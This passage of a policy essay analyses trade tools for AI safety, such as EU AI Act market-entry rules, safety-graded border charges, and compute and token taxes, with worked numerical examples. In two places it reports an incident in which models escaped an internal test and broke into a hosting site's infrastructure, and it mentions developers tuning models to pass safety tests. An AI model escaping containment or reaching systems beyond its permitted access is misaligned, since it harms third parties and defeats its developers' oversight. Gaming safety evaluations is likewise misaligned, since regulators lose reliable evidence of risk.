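The agreement is more fragile if one member is much larger than the rest. Suppose that trade with one of the ten is worth 15 to each of the other nine, and that this large state announces it will keep trading with the outsider. A small member that stays in the agreement keeps trade worth 24 with the eight other small members, while following the large state would bring it 20, so it stays if it expects the others to stay. But if one other small member leaves, staying is worth 21 and leaving is worth 23, and each further departure widens the gap. Trager and colleagues say that the exit of a few key markets might set off such a cascade. They also concede that an agreement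 with this requirement would take more political will to launch than one that only asked states to enforce the ban.

The organisation has to withdraw a violator's certificate before any state has to enforce the ban against it. States may free-ride here too, since no government wants to lead the case against a large trading partner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Over the next two years it did not add Russia to its public lists of countries with weak controls, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those states to join, but it would also give a say over certificates to the governments whose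 violations would do the most harm.

### The aviation, shipping and finance bodies behind the proposal

Trager and colleagues base their design on three organisations that audit states and leave other states to act on the findings. They give results for aviation and finance. The shipping figures come from port inspections in Europe and the North Atlantic.

| Organisation | What it audits | Who acts on the findings | Record |
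|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | How states oversee their airlines and airports | National regulators, who can bar a country's airlines | 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, 23 in 2019 |
| International Maritime Organization | How states apply shipping rules | Port authorities, who can detain ships or turn them away | Inspections ending in detention fell from about 1 in 10 around 2000 to about 1 in 25 in the early 2020s |
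| FATF | States' laws against money laundering, and how well they work | Governments and banks, who treat listed countries as risky | 36% of countries in compliance in 2012, 76% in 2022 |

The aviation record looks the most impressive, because passenger numbers rose many thousandfold over the same period. But it measures safety, not compliance, and better engines, radar and weather forecasts must account for much of the improvement. Aviation regulators can also choose a mild penalty. When the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. A government will impose a penalty like that more readily than it will cut off a neighbour's whole industry, but the proposed AI ban has no intermediate step.

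Shipping faces an extreme form of leakage because a shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's tonnage. Port authorities respond by inspecting ships regardless of where they are registered. Detentions have fallen, but this is only rough evidence of better compliance, since European inspectors changed how they select ships in 2011. Still, shipping's experience suggests that importing states would want to test AI models as well as rely on certificates, particularly if developers began moving to the certified state with the least demanding regulator.

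An audit of laws can miss weak enforcement. The same 2022 FATF review found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but fewer than one in ten applied them effectively. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself has declined. They propose that the AI organisation judge results as well as laws, as the FATF now does, but there is less agreement on what counts as a good result in AI safety than on how to count plane crashes.

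The great powers also have more reason to cooperate on aviation than on AI, because they all want safe flights. Trager and colleagues point out that their interests in AI are further apart, and that some may see an inspection body as a way to learn about rivals' technology.

### The EU AI Act as an entry condition

The EU can impose its conditions without an international body because it applies them to anyone who sells there. Article 2 of the AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU. It must also document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the provider must also test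 it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 2 also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if its output is used in the Union. Suppose a European bank sends its loan applications to a contractor abroad, who scores them with an AI system and sends back the results. The system never enters the EU, but the Act still applies to it. Without this rule, the bank could avoid the law by outsourcing the work. Most of the rule's effect is still to come, because it covers AI systems and not the general-purpose models behind them, and the duties for systems that assess creditworthiness begin only in December 2027. The rule is also narrower than a ban on goods made with the help of AI, because a credit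 score is plainly an output but a car designed with the help of AI probably isn't.

The EU's stated reason for its copyright rule comes closest to the logic of a border adjustment. Under Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should follow the copyright duty wherever they trained their models. The aim is "a level playing field" in which "no provider should be able to gain a competitive advantage in the Union market" through lower copyright standards. Developers could realistically gain such an advantage by training abroad. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped part of its British case against the AI developer Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

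CBAM handles the equivalent problem in steel by charging importers. The AI Act instead requires foreign developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect publishers who opt out of having their work used for training, so no one has to calculate how much a developer saved by training under looser rules. But a duty to have a policy is weaker than a duty to pay. Courts may still disagree about how far the rule governs training outside Europe, because the recital that extends it there is not binding in itself.

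Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If it earned more than that from European customers each year, it might prefer to pay the fine and change nothing. The Commission can prevent this by restricting the model's sale or ordering its withdrawal, which makes compliance with the Act a condition of access to the European market.

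Even so, a developer can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's prior approval, and the regulator can object afterward. China is stricter, requiring foreign and domestic developers to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public there, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). That screening mainly checks whether the model obeys China's content controls, so a dangerous model could presumably pass if it avoided politically sensitive output.

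The EU's AI Act protects European developers against less regulated rivals in the EU but not in other markets, as an import charge would without an export rebate. A European company that sells one model everywhere bears the cost of the EU's rules on all its sales, and the EU cannot refund a safety test on exports as it could a tax.

### What the Act cannot reach

A developer can avoid the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by not offering a model in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that could handle images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, but a company could do the same over safety rules.

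Whether a developer complies with a safety rule or leaves the market depends on what the market is worth. If compliance costs a developer 10 in each market, and it would otherwise earn a profit of 40 in the EU and 8 in Britain, it will comply in the EU and leave Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, raises the concern that developers could leave a market of Britain's size in this way. But if Britain accepted the tests that the developer had already passed for the EU, the extra cost of selling there would be close to zero. A smaller country can therefore keep an entry condition most easily by adopting a larger market's requirements, though it will have little say over what they are.

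In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht observes that market-entry rules can affect development in practice, for much the same reasons as the Brussels effect. But he thinks safety advocates in middle powers overrate their leverage over the United States and China, and should focus on how their own countries use AI. He doubts that leverage most when a developer earns little in Europe or is racing for something more valuable than European sales.

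Foreign governments can also withhold models. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. European regulators had no part in the decision. Entry conditions give a government influence over developers who want to sell to its citizens, but no influence over a product that another government blocks from export.

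The largest gap is in what developers do before they sell anything. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. Yet a model can cause harm at that stage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. This suggests that the Act has already affected a foreign developer's behaviour, or at least that OpenAI saw a reason to keep the regulator informed, one that a developer with no European customers would not have had.

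A state can benefit from incident reports that another state requires. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that the United States could require companies to send American authorities any incident report that they send to the EU. This would place very little burden on developers and, unlike a sales ban, would remain just as useful if other countries copied it.

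### American and middle-power versions

A Chinese model, Kimi K3, prompted writers in the United States to take up market access in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI released it in July at a far lower price than comparable American models, and then let anyone download it. American officials accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied, and suggested various restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security proposed instead that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, pass the same tests before being sold in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and regulators could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a flaw.

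Applying the same safety test to domestic and foreign models would make a market access rule harder to use for protectionism. A ban on Chinese models would reward American developers for their nationality and shut out Chinese companies however careful they became, whereas a common test would let them qualify by becoming more careful. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* adds that each country is likely to shut out the other's models eventually if neither has security guarantees, so exporters on both sides could benefit from a test that both governments trust.

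Kimi K3 also shows a weakness in any market-access rule. The United States could stop cloud companies from offering the model and banks from using it, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The rule would protect honest customers from faulty software and careful developers from being undercut. It would do much less against deliberate misuse, unless Moonshot valued American sales enough to test the model before releasing it anywhere.

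*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a much more aggressive plan, in which a coalition would try to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. An outsider could not avoid these penalties, some of which go beyond trade, by making safer products for the coalition's market.

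The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would pass both thresholds, so neither superpower would have to join first. But a coalition with a fifth of the world economy would have much less leverage than the founders of the Montreal Protocol had, especially if it had to buy its chips and best models from the countries it was trying to restrain.

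Two related proposals rely mainly on restricting access to hardware. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only states that complied with international safeguards import the most advanced chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin its pressure on non-members with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Both proposals are more useful against a state that needs foreign chips than against one that can make its own.

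### Whether anyone has proposed a CBAM for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out "CBAM for AI safety". The idea exists mainly as an analogy that people can connect to the related designs above and to a few proposals that borrow other parts of climate policy.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes that AI companies hold allowances for the FLOP they use in running their models. It coins the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid buying allowances, which is close to the problem that CBAM addresses. To discourage relocation, it proposes giving the allowances away, as the EU did for heavy industry, according to a benchmark based on energy use. Foreign developers that sell into the market would still need no allowances. The scheme also rewards energy efficiency, so a company could benefit from it while running a dangerous but efficient model.

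Christoph links his compute permits to safety through a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations of each developer. Countries in a coalition could recognise one another's audits. He does not propose a charge at the border, but a true border adjustment would follow naturally from his scheme. A state with such permits could require foreign developers to surrender them for the models they sold there, minus any they had already surrendered at home.

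*What will be the tariff on AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses "tariff" to mean a tax that would make an AI service cost as much as a person doing the same work. Such a tax would protect jobs from AI of any origin, and a developer could not reduce it by making its model safer.

An advantage of a charge over the entry conditions that governments and researchers have favoured so far is that it could vary with how far a developer falls short of a safety standard. Under a ban, a developer that falls slightly short loses the whole market, which is so harsh that regulators may overlook the failure. A charge would be small for that developer and large for one that had done no safety work, but officials would first have to quantify the difference between them.

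## What an AI border charge would be levied on

A safety shortfall has no unit comparable to CBAM's tonne of carbon dioxide, because the same omission can do very different amounts of harm. Two developers might both skip a test of whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. The omission does no harm if the model is too weak to help anybody, but it might be disastrous if the model could guide an amateur. The argument's third premise is that officials can still find something to measure or check at the border.

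An importing jurisdiction has four main options for what to levy the charge on. It could estimate the harm a model is likely to do, or the money the developer saved by not following its rules. Or it could charge for something easier to count, such as training compute, or tokens and revenue at the point of use.

| Basis of the charge | Who holds the data | How officials could check | How a developer could avoid it |
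|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Nobody, though developers and testers hold relevant results | Independent tests of the model | Tune the model to pass the tests |
| Avoided compliance cost | The developer's accountants | An audit, with domestic developers' costs for comparison | Book ordinary work as safety work |
| Training compute | The developer and the data centre's owner | Usage logs, chip counts and training time | Train in secret, or build on somebody else's model |
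| Tokens or revenue | The seller and its cloud provider | Billing records | Under-report sales, or let customers run the model themselves |

### Expected harm

A Pigouvian tax would charge each developer for the expected harm its model does to other people. If an auditor thinks a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a €1 trillion disaster, the annual charge would be €10 million. A second auditor who puts the chance at one in a million would charge €1 million, and no record of past disasters could settle which is right. Two inspectors measuring a steelworks' emissions would not disagree by a factor of ten. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes estimates of probability and expected harm for catastrophic risks as "inherently speculative".

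The harm also depends on what other developers have done. If five equally capable models without safeguards are already on sale, a sixth adds little danger, because an attacker could have used any of the others. A charge equal to the added harm would be high for the first careless developer and close to zero for the sixth, although both behaved the same way.

Officials could more easily measure frequent, smaller harms such as fraud, since banks and police can count cases. But a victim seldom knows which model the fraudster used.

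A more practical version would base the charge on test results instead of an estimate of harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on public benchmarks, but warns that a firm might satisfy the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk. It also warns that a firm may treat any charge for danger as a cost of doing business and carry on. This is a more serious problem when money cannot repair the harm, as with an engineered pandemic.

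### Avoided compliance cost

A strict border adjustment would be based only on how much a foreign developer saved by not following the domestic rules, so officials would not need to estimate harm.

If the rules cost a typical domestic developer €15 million in staff, outside testers and security, and a foreign rival spends €5 million on the same things, the rival saves €10 million. If it makes 20% of its sales in the market that imposes the charge, it would owe 20% of that saving, or €2 million. Officials have some experience with this kind of work from anti-dumping cases, in which they send foreign exporters questionnaires about production costs, inspect their books on site and use other available figures when a company refuses to cooperate.

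An AI developer's accounts would be harder to interpret than a steel exporter's. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, but a developer could report the whole cost as safety work. Accounts also show spending rather than results, so a company that invented a test at a tenth of the usual price would appear to have cut its testing by 90%.

The largest saving may come from avoiding delay, which would not appear in the accounts. If the domestic rules delay a release by two months, and each month is worth €30 million in profit, the foreign developer gains another €60 million by releasing at once. Its share of the bill would then be €14 million instead of €2 million. To charge for this, officials would have to estimate how long the skipped test would have taken and what the developer would have earned in that time.

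A price list would avoid some of these problems. Officials could work out what domestic developers pay on average for each required measure, and charge foreign developers that amount for each one they skipped. They would then have to check only which measures a developer took, not what it spent. A developer could still run a perfunctory version of each test, so the list would need minimum standards. The Cato Institute's complaint that differences between regulatory standards are hard to quantify would still apply to the delay, but much less to the testers' fees.

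### Training compute

Compute is much easier to count. The developer and the data centre's owner both know how long a model was trained and on how many chips. Large cloud companies already collect data on how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) in *Position*, a paper that argues for research into token taxes.

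An outsider can make a rough estimate of training compute without the developer's logs. A cluster of 29,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed. Real training runs achieve only part of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The total would be 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of full speed and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%. This range is wide for calculating a tax, but it is far narrower than the range of the auditors' estimates of expected harm.

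A charge on compute would depend on the size of a training run, not the care that went into it. Suppose a jurisdiction charges €0.5 million per 10^24 FLOP, multiplied by the share of a developer's sales made there. Two foreign developers each make 20% of their sales there. One trained its model with 10^26 FLOP and tested it thoroughly, while the other used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and did no testing.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
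|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Charge on the whole run | €50 million | €15 million |
| 20% share | €10 million | €3 million |

The careful developer pays more than three times as much. If a tenth of its compute went into making the model safer, €1 million of its bill is a tax on that work. The jurisdiction could exempt it, but would then need someone to decide which computations counted as safety work.

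The charge could still be reasonable if the larger model were more dangerous despite the testing. Compute is some indication of danger, which is why the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for stricter duties. But regulators use a threshold only to decide which companies to examine, whereas a charge per FLOP makes companies pay for compute as if it were the harm itself.

Christoph's risk multiplier would require more permits per FLOP from developers with weaker safeguards. This could make the careless developer owe more than the careful one, but only if its multiplier were more than 3.3 times the careful developer's. At four times, the careless developer would owe €12 million and the careful one €10 million. The evaluators who set the multiplier would be making the judgement about safety that counting FLOPs was supposed to avoid.

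A fixed charge for training is also hard on small sellers. If the careless developer earned only €10 million worldwide, its sales in the charging market would be €2 million and its bill €3 million, so it would leave that market. For a large company with the same model, the charge would be a minor cost.

Developers could avoid the charge by training in a country that does not share data-centre records, or by describing part of a run as an unrelated experiment. They could also start from someone else's model and report only the compute they added. Officials could count the original training too, but if several companies had built on the same model, each would say that another had already paid. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that a tax on every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting general models to their own uses, which sometimes makes the models better suited to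 the task.

Legitimate gains in training efficiency would also erode the charge. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the compute, the charge would halve without a matching fall in the danger.

### How dearer compute affects safety

A charge on training compute might still make AI safer by making compute more expensive for everyone. In the example, each additional 10^24 FLOP adds €0.1 million to a developer's border charges. If the developer rents chips for €2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their full speed, that computation costs about €1.4 million before the charge, so the charge raises the price of compute by about 7%.

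The 2023 model of Jensen and colleagues examines what such a price rise does. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. These produce a level of performance *p* and a level of safety *s*:

*p* = *B* × Xₚ^β

*s* = *A* × Xₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponent β shows how quickly performance grows with compute, and α shows how quickly safety does. The exponent θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so at θ = 0 a more capable model is no harder to make safe.

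The quantity *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine chances in ten. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does, σ, is the product of their separate chances. A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of the total performance. Winning is worth 1 and a disaster costs each developer *d*, so its expected payoff is:

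σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(Xₛ + Xₚ)

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety shows that safety is proportional to Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ), so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θβ is greater than α, a larger budget divided in the same way produces a more capable but less safe model. More expensive compute then leads developers to buy less, which makes their models less capable but safer.

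In the next table, α and β are both 0.5, so the turning point is θ = 1. The table starts with two developers that each have 9 to 1 odds of not causing a disaster, which gives an 81% chance that neither causes one.

| θ | Effect of doubling all compute on each developer's odds of safety | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.19 | 83.6% |
| 1 | No change | 81% |
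| 1.5 | Multiplied by 0.84 | 78.0% |

A compute charge would therefore help at θ = 1.5 and hurt at θ = 0.5. The table holds the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers would also change that split when the price changed. Jensen and colleagues accounted for this by solving for both choices together.

Nobody knows the value of the exponent θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study, in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, as a sign that cheaper compute might sometimes increase safety. But that study concerned chatbots' conversational behavior more than their capacity for serious harm. The escape of OpenAI's models from an internal test in July 2026 suggests that cheaper compute might instead reduce safety, since a weaker model could not have broken out, but one incident is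 not enough to estimate θ.

#### When rivals pay different prices

A border charge that depends on sales would raise the price of additional compute more for developers with a larger share of their sales in the charging market. A developer with 60% of its sales there would pay €0.3 million for each additional 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as one with 20%. The results for identical rivals would therefore no longer apply, and those for unequal prices are less clear-cut.

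Jensen and colleagues gave one of two developers compute at half price. In one set of cases, the subsidised developer was twice as productive as its rival at improving performance. If either developer could cause a disaster and θ was low, subsidising the stronger developer was worse for safety than subsidising the weaker one, because the weaker one neglected safety to keep up. At higher values of θ, subsidising the stronger developer was safer, because its larger lead let it spend more on safety. At the highest values, giving no subsidy was safest.

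In the model, subsidising the developer that worries more about disasters is safer only in some cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve, provided that its rival thinks safety is much easier. If their beliefs are closer together, the subsidy can do more for safety in the hands of the less worried developer. That developer no longer has to cut corners to compete, and the more worried one would have cut few anyway.

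These were subsidies, not charges, but they suggest that governments cannot count on making the race safer by raising a careless developer's costs, because the developer may respond by spending even less on safety.

The model's results are regularities found by solving it on a computer at many chosen parameter values, not proofs. Most of them concern two developers, who cannot enter or leave the race. Compute is the only input, so developers cannot respond to a higher price by hiring more researchers. Compute also has a single price, so the model does not cover a charge that exempts safety work. Such a charge would probably work better than one without the exemption, because it would make performance more expensive without also raising the price of safety.

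A tariff on imported chips, like the one the United States now charges on some chips, is a poor substitute for an AI border charge. It raises the costs of domestic data centres but not a foreign developer's training costs, which is the opposite of what a border adjustment should do.

### Tokens and revenue at the point of use

A government can charge a foreign developer more easily for what it sells than for how it trained its model. Several American politicians and researchers proposed taxes of this kind in 2026, mostly for reasons other than safety. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay, from data-centre operators and chip importers to AI companies and employers. Ramzanali's aims include making companies pay their fair share, discouraging layoffs and limiting corporate power.

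Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes token taxes as one of several progressive plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. A bill reported in September would tax tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also proposed a token tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Tom Steyer proposed one too, as a candidate for governor of California, and wanted to put the revenue into a public investment fund.

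The proposals differ on who should pay. Steyer's tax would have applied to large-scale corporate use and spared consumers. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. Their tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, so a 10% tax on €1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. They want the revenue to pay for the effects of automation on wages and public budgets.

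#### Taxing where the customer is

The most useful feature of this proposal for a border charge is that a developer would owe the tax in the country where it bills the customer, wherever its servers are. A company that moved its data centre from Greece to a tax haven would still owe the same tax on its Greek sales. This is the *destination principle*, which governments already apply in value added tax (VAT).

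*Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), describes how VAT is collected on services that arrive over the internet. A foreign seller can register through a simplified procedure without opening a local office. A business customer can report the purchase and pay the tax itself. Online marketplaces can also collect the tax from the sellers that use them. A government could use all three methods to charge for foreign AI services without stopping anything at a physical border.

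Hebous and colleagues are more critical of digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the gross revenue of large internet companies. They find that countries imported fewer digital services after adopting these taxes, as one would expect if sellers passed the tax on to their customers. Passing it on would be a drawback for a government that hopes to take a share of foreign profits, but less of a drawback for a safety charge, because a careless developer that raises its prices will lose some customers to a careful one.

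#### What token counts leave out

A flat tax on tokens or revenue would not by itself favour a careful developer over a careless one. Suppose the careful developer charges €10 per million tokens, including €1 for safety work, and the careless one charges €9. A 10% tax raises the prices to €11 and €9.90, widening the gap from €1 to €1.10. A tax of €2 per million tokens leaves the gap at €1. Closing it requires a higher rate for the careless developer.

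Tokens are also a poor measure of danger. An office that summarises documents all day may use billions of them, while somebody planning an attack might need only a few thousand. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tax on tokens or model access also misses much of the training and development that comes before any sale.

A token is also not a standard unit. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies between languages. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that if a government cannot identify the base of a tax, it is "in trouble". A charge set as a percentage of the customer's bill largely avoids this problem, because officials then need to know the amount paid rather than the number of tokens.

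They still need token counts to catch false reports. A developer could understate its output, secretly use a cheaper model than the one it billed for, or hide the tokens a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts in three stages. They would first test the reported number without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as CBAM applies default values to factories that do not report. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model had produced its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet made the first two stages work, so for now a government would need the outside audits, which are the most intrusive stage.

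### Open-weight models and AI inside other products

All of these charges depend on a seller, and an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, may not have one. A company that runs such a model on its own chips buys no tokens and gives the developer no revenue to tax. A charge that multiplies training compute by the share of sales is zero if there are no sales.

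Officials could charge cloud companies that host an open model for paying customers. That would raise the price of a carelessly developed open model relative to a carefully developed one, which would protect domestic developers from being undercut. It would put little pressure on the open model's developer, who may earn nothing from the host.

To find companies that run models on their own machines, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into secure hardware that could confirm what the chips are doing. A register would find a large corporate data centre more easily than a few chips in an office.

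*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* mentions that a tax aimed at profits might exempt open-weight models. The same exemption in a safety charge would favour models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

AI inside other products raises a different problem. A foreign software company might sell accounting software to a European firm for €100 a month and use a model in a third country to read the invoices. The model's developer bills the software company, so no tokens are sold in Europe, and the European firm's receipt shows only a subscription. The software company could report how much it spent on the model for each customer, and Europe could apply the charge to that amount. But if the software company trained its own model, there would be no separate purchase to report.

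An AI charge would be even harder to apply to physical goods. Officials can base a carbon charge on the metal in a manufactured product, but nothing in a car shows how much AI was used to design it. For that, they would have only the manufacturer's own records. A charge could, however, cover a voice assistant that keeps sending requests to a model while the owner drives.

A sensible charge would therefore cover only AI services and those products whose sellers keep paying to use a model. It would leave some AI from careless developers uncharged and give companies a reason to move their use of AI to an earlier stage of production.

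### Whether taxing an input wastes output

Many economists object to compute taxes even where officials can measure compute accurately. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than the things firms use to produce other things. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies this result to AI.

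An insurer, for example, can process a batch of claims with compute that costs 10 or staff who cost 12, so it uses compute. If the government adds a tax of 3 on the compute, the insurer switches to staff. The economy then spends 12 on work that could have been done for 10, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the insurance policy would have raised money without changing how the insurer handled claims.

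For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses. They would keep taxes on compute mainly for a later economy in which autonomous AI systems own and accumulate much of the capital. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare a compute tax today to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

The calculation changes if the activity harms other people. If the insurer's use of compute imposes a cost of 3 on outsiders, the true cost of using it is 13, and the tax saves the economy 1 by making the insurer choose staff at 12. Korinek and Lockwood do not dispute this. They state that their paper is about raising revenue and leaves aside taxes meant to correct externalities, including existential risks. They also list taxing harmful externalities among the standard lessons for present-day economies.

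In 2025, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave another reason to depart from the rule. They argued that when redistributing income is costly, a government may do better to discourage technology that replaces workers. That argument could support taxes on compute or tokens, though again not for safety reasons.

The corrective argument depends on charging for the right thing at about the right rate. If the harm in the example were only 1, the true cost of compute would be 11, but a tax of 3 would still push the insurer to use staff at 12, wasting 1. A general compute tax would also charge for the insurer's software, which is unlikely to endanger anybody in the way that a frontier model without safeguards might. The reply to Korinek and Lockwood is therefore much stronger for a charge on missing safeguards than for a charge on compute.

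Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that compute may benefit outsiders, because other companies learn from each advance and build new products on it. The right tax could then be negative. He is wary of all such arguments, since people can claim whatever externality suits them. But the benefits and dangers he mentions need not come from the same activities. A developer that adds safeguards to its model gives up few of the benefits, so a government could charge for models that lack safeguards and still subsidise compute.

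There is also no reason to exempt businesses from a corrective charge. An intruder who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether the account is personal or corporate. Exempting business use would remove some of the most capable and heavily used AI systems from the charge.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes taxes on technology, predicts that an American compute tax would cause leakage, sending investment abroad without slowing AI development worldwide. It notes that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. Albrecht likewise expects training to move to Canada or the Gulf states.

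This is a good argument against taxing compute only where it happens. It is weaker against a destination-based charge, because a developer that trained in Brazil would owe the same on its American sales as one that trained in Texas, though moving training abroad would still save money on sales to the rest of the world. ITIF's remaining arguments, that AI will not cause mass unemployment or erode the tax base, apply to the revenue proposals and not to a safety charge.

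### Combining sales with a safety grade

The most workable design would levy the charge on a developer's revenue in the market, at a rate set by the developer's safety grade. Billing records are fairly reliable for large sellers, and evaluators would only have to sort developers into a few grades rather than estimate the monetary cost of a catastrophe.

Suppose domestic developers spend 3% of their revenue on the required measures. A foreign developer with €200 million of sales in the market would pay nothing if it had taken all of the measures, 1.5% (€3 million) if it had taken about half, and 3% (€6 million) if it had taken none. A developer that refused to provide evidence would pay as if it had taken none, so a careful developer would have a reason to let evaluators in if the inspection cost it less than €6 million.

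Small differences would matter a lot near a grade boundary. A developer that just missed the top grade would pay €3 million a year, money it could instead spend on better safeguards or on learning to pass the test. More grades would make the jumps in the charge smaller but require finer judgements. If there were only two grades and developers that failed were banned, the system would become an entry condition like the certification that Trager and colleagues propose, but for developers instead of states.

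The 3% also leaves out the profit that domestic developers lose while they wait for test results. Officials could add an allowance for it, but foreign developers would dispute the amount. If the delay cost domestic developers another 4% of revenue, a 7% charge would still match domestic costs, while a 10% charge would include a trade penalty of three percentage points. Without an agreed figure for the delay, a government could present a penalty of that size as an adjustment, and an exporter would find it hard to prove otherwise.

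## Whether trade pressure would change what governments do

A foreign government will give in to trade pressure only if it would lose more by holding out than by regulating. Suppose four of the five equal states already regulate. If the fifth stays out, it saves the 10 that its own rule would cost, gives up the 8 in safety that the rule would bring it, and gains 5 in business from the other four. That leaves it 7 better off outside, so it will join only if staying out would make it lose more than 7 in some other way.

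A border adjustment removes part of that advantage. Suppose 3 of the 5 comes from sales in the members' own markets, and an import charge returns those sales to the members' developers. The outsider is still 4 better off staying out. An adjustment therefore limits leakage, but inducing a state to join takes a larger penalty. Using the adjustment as well lowers the penalty needed from 7 to 4.

The penalty each member has to impose also depends on the number of members. The next table uses the payoffs with leakage and no adjustment, and leaves out any trade a new member would lose by penalising the states still outside.

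| Members already inside | Advantage of staying out | Penalty each member must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.75 |

A lone founder has to do more than three times as much damage as each member of a founding group of four. In the models of climate clubs, larger founding groups could similarly demand a higher carbon price.

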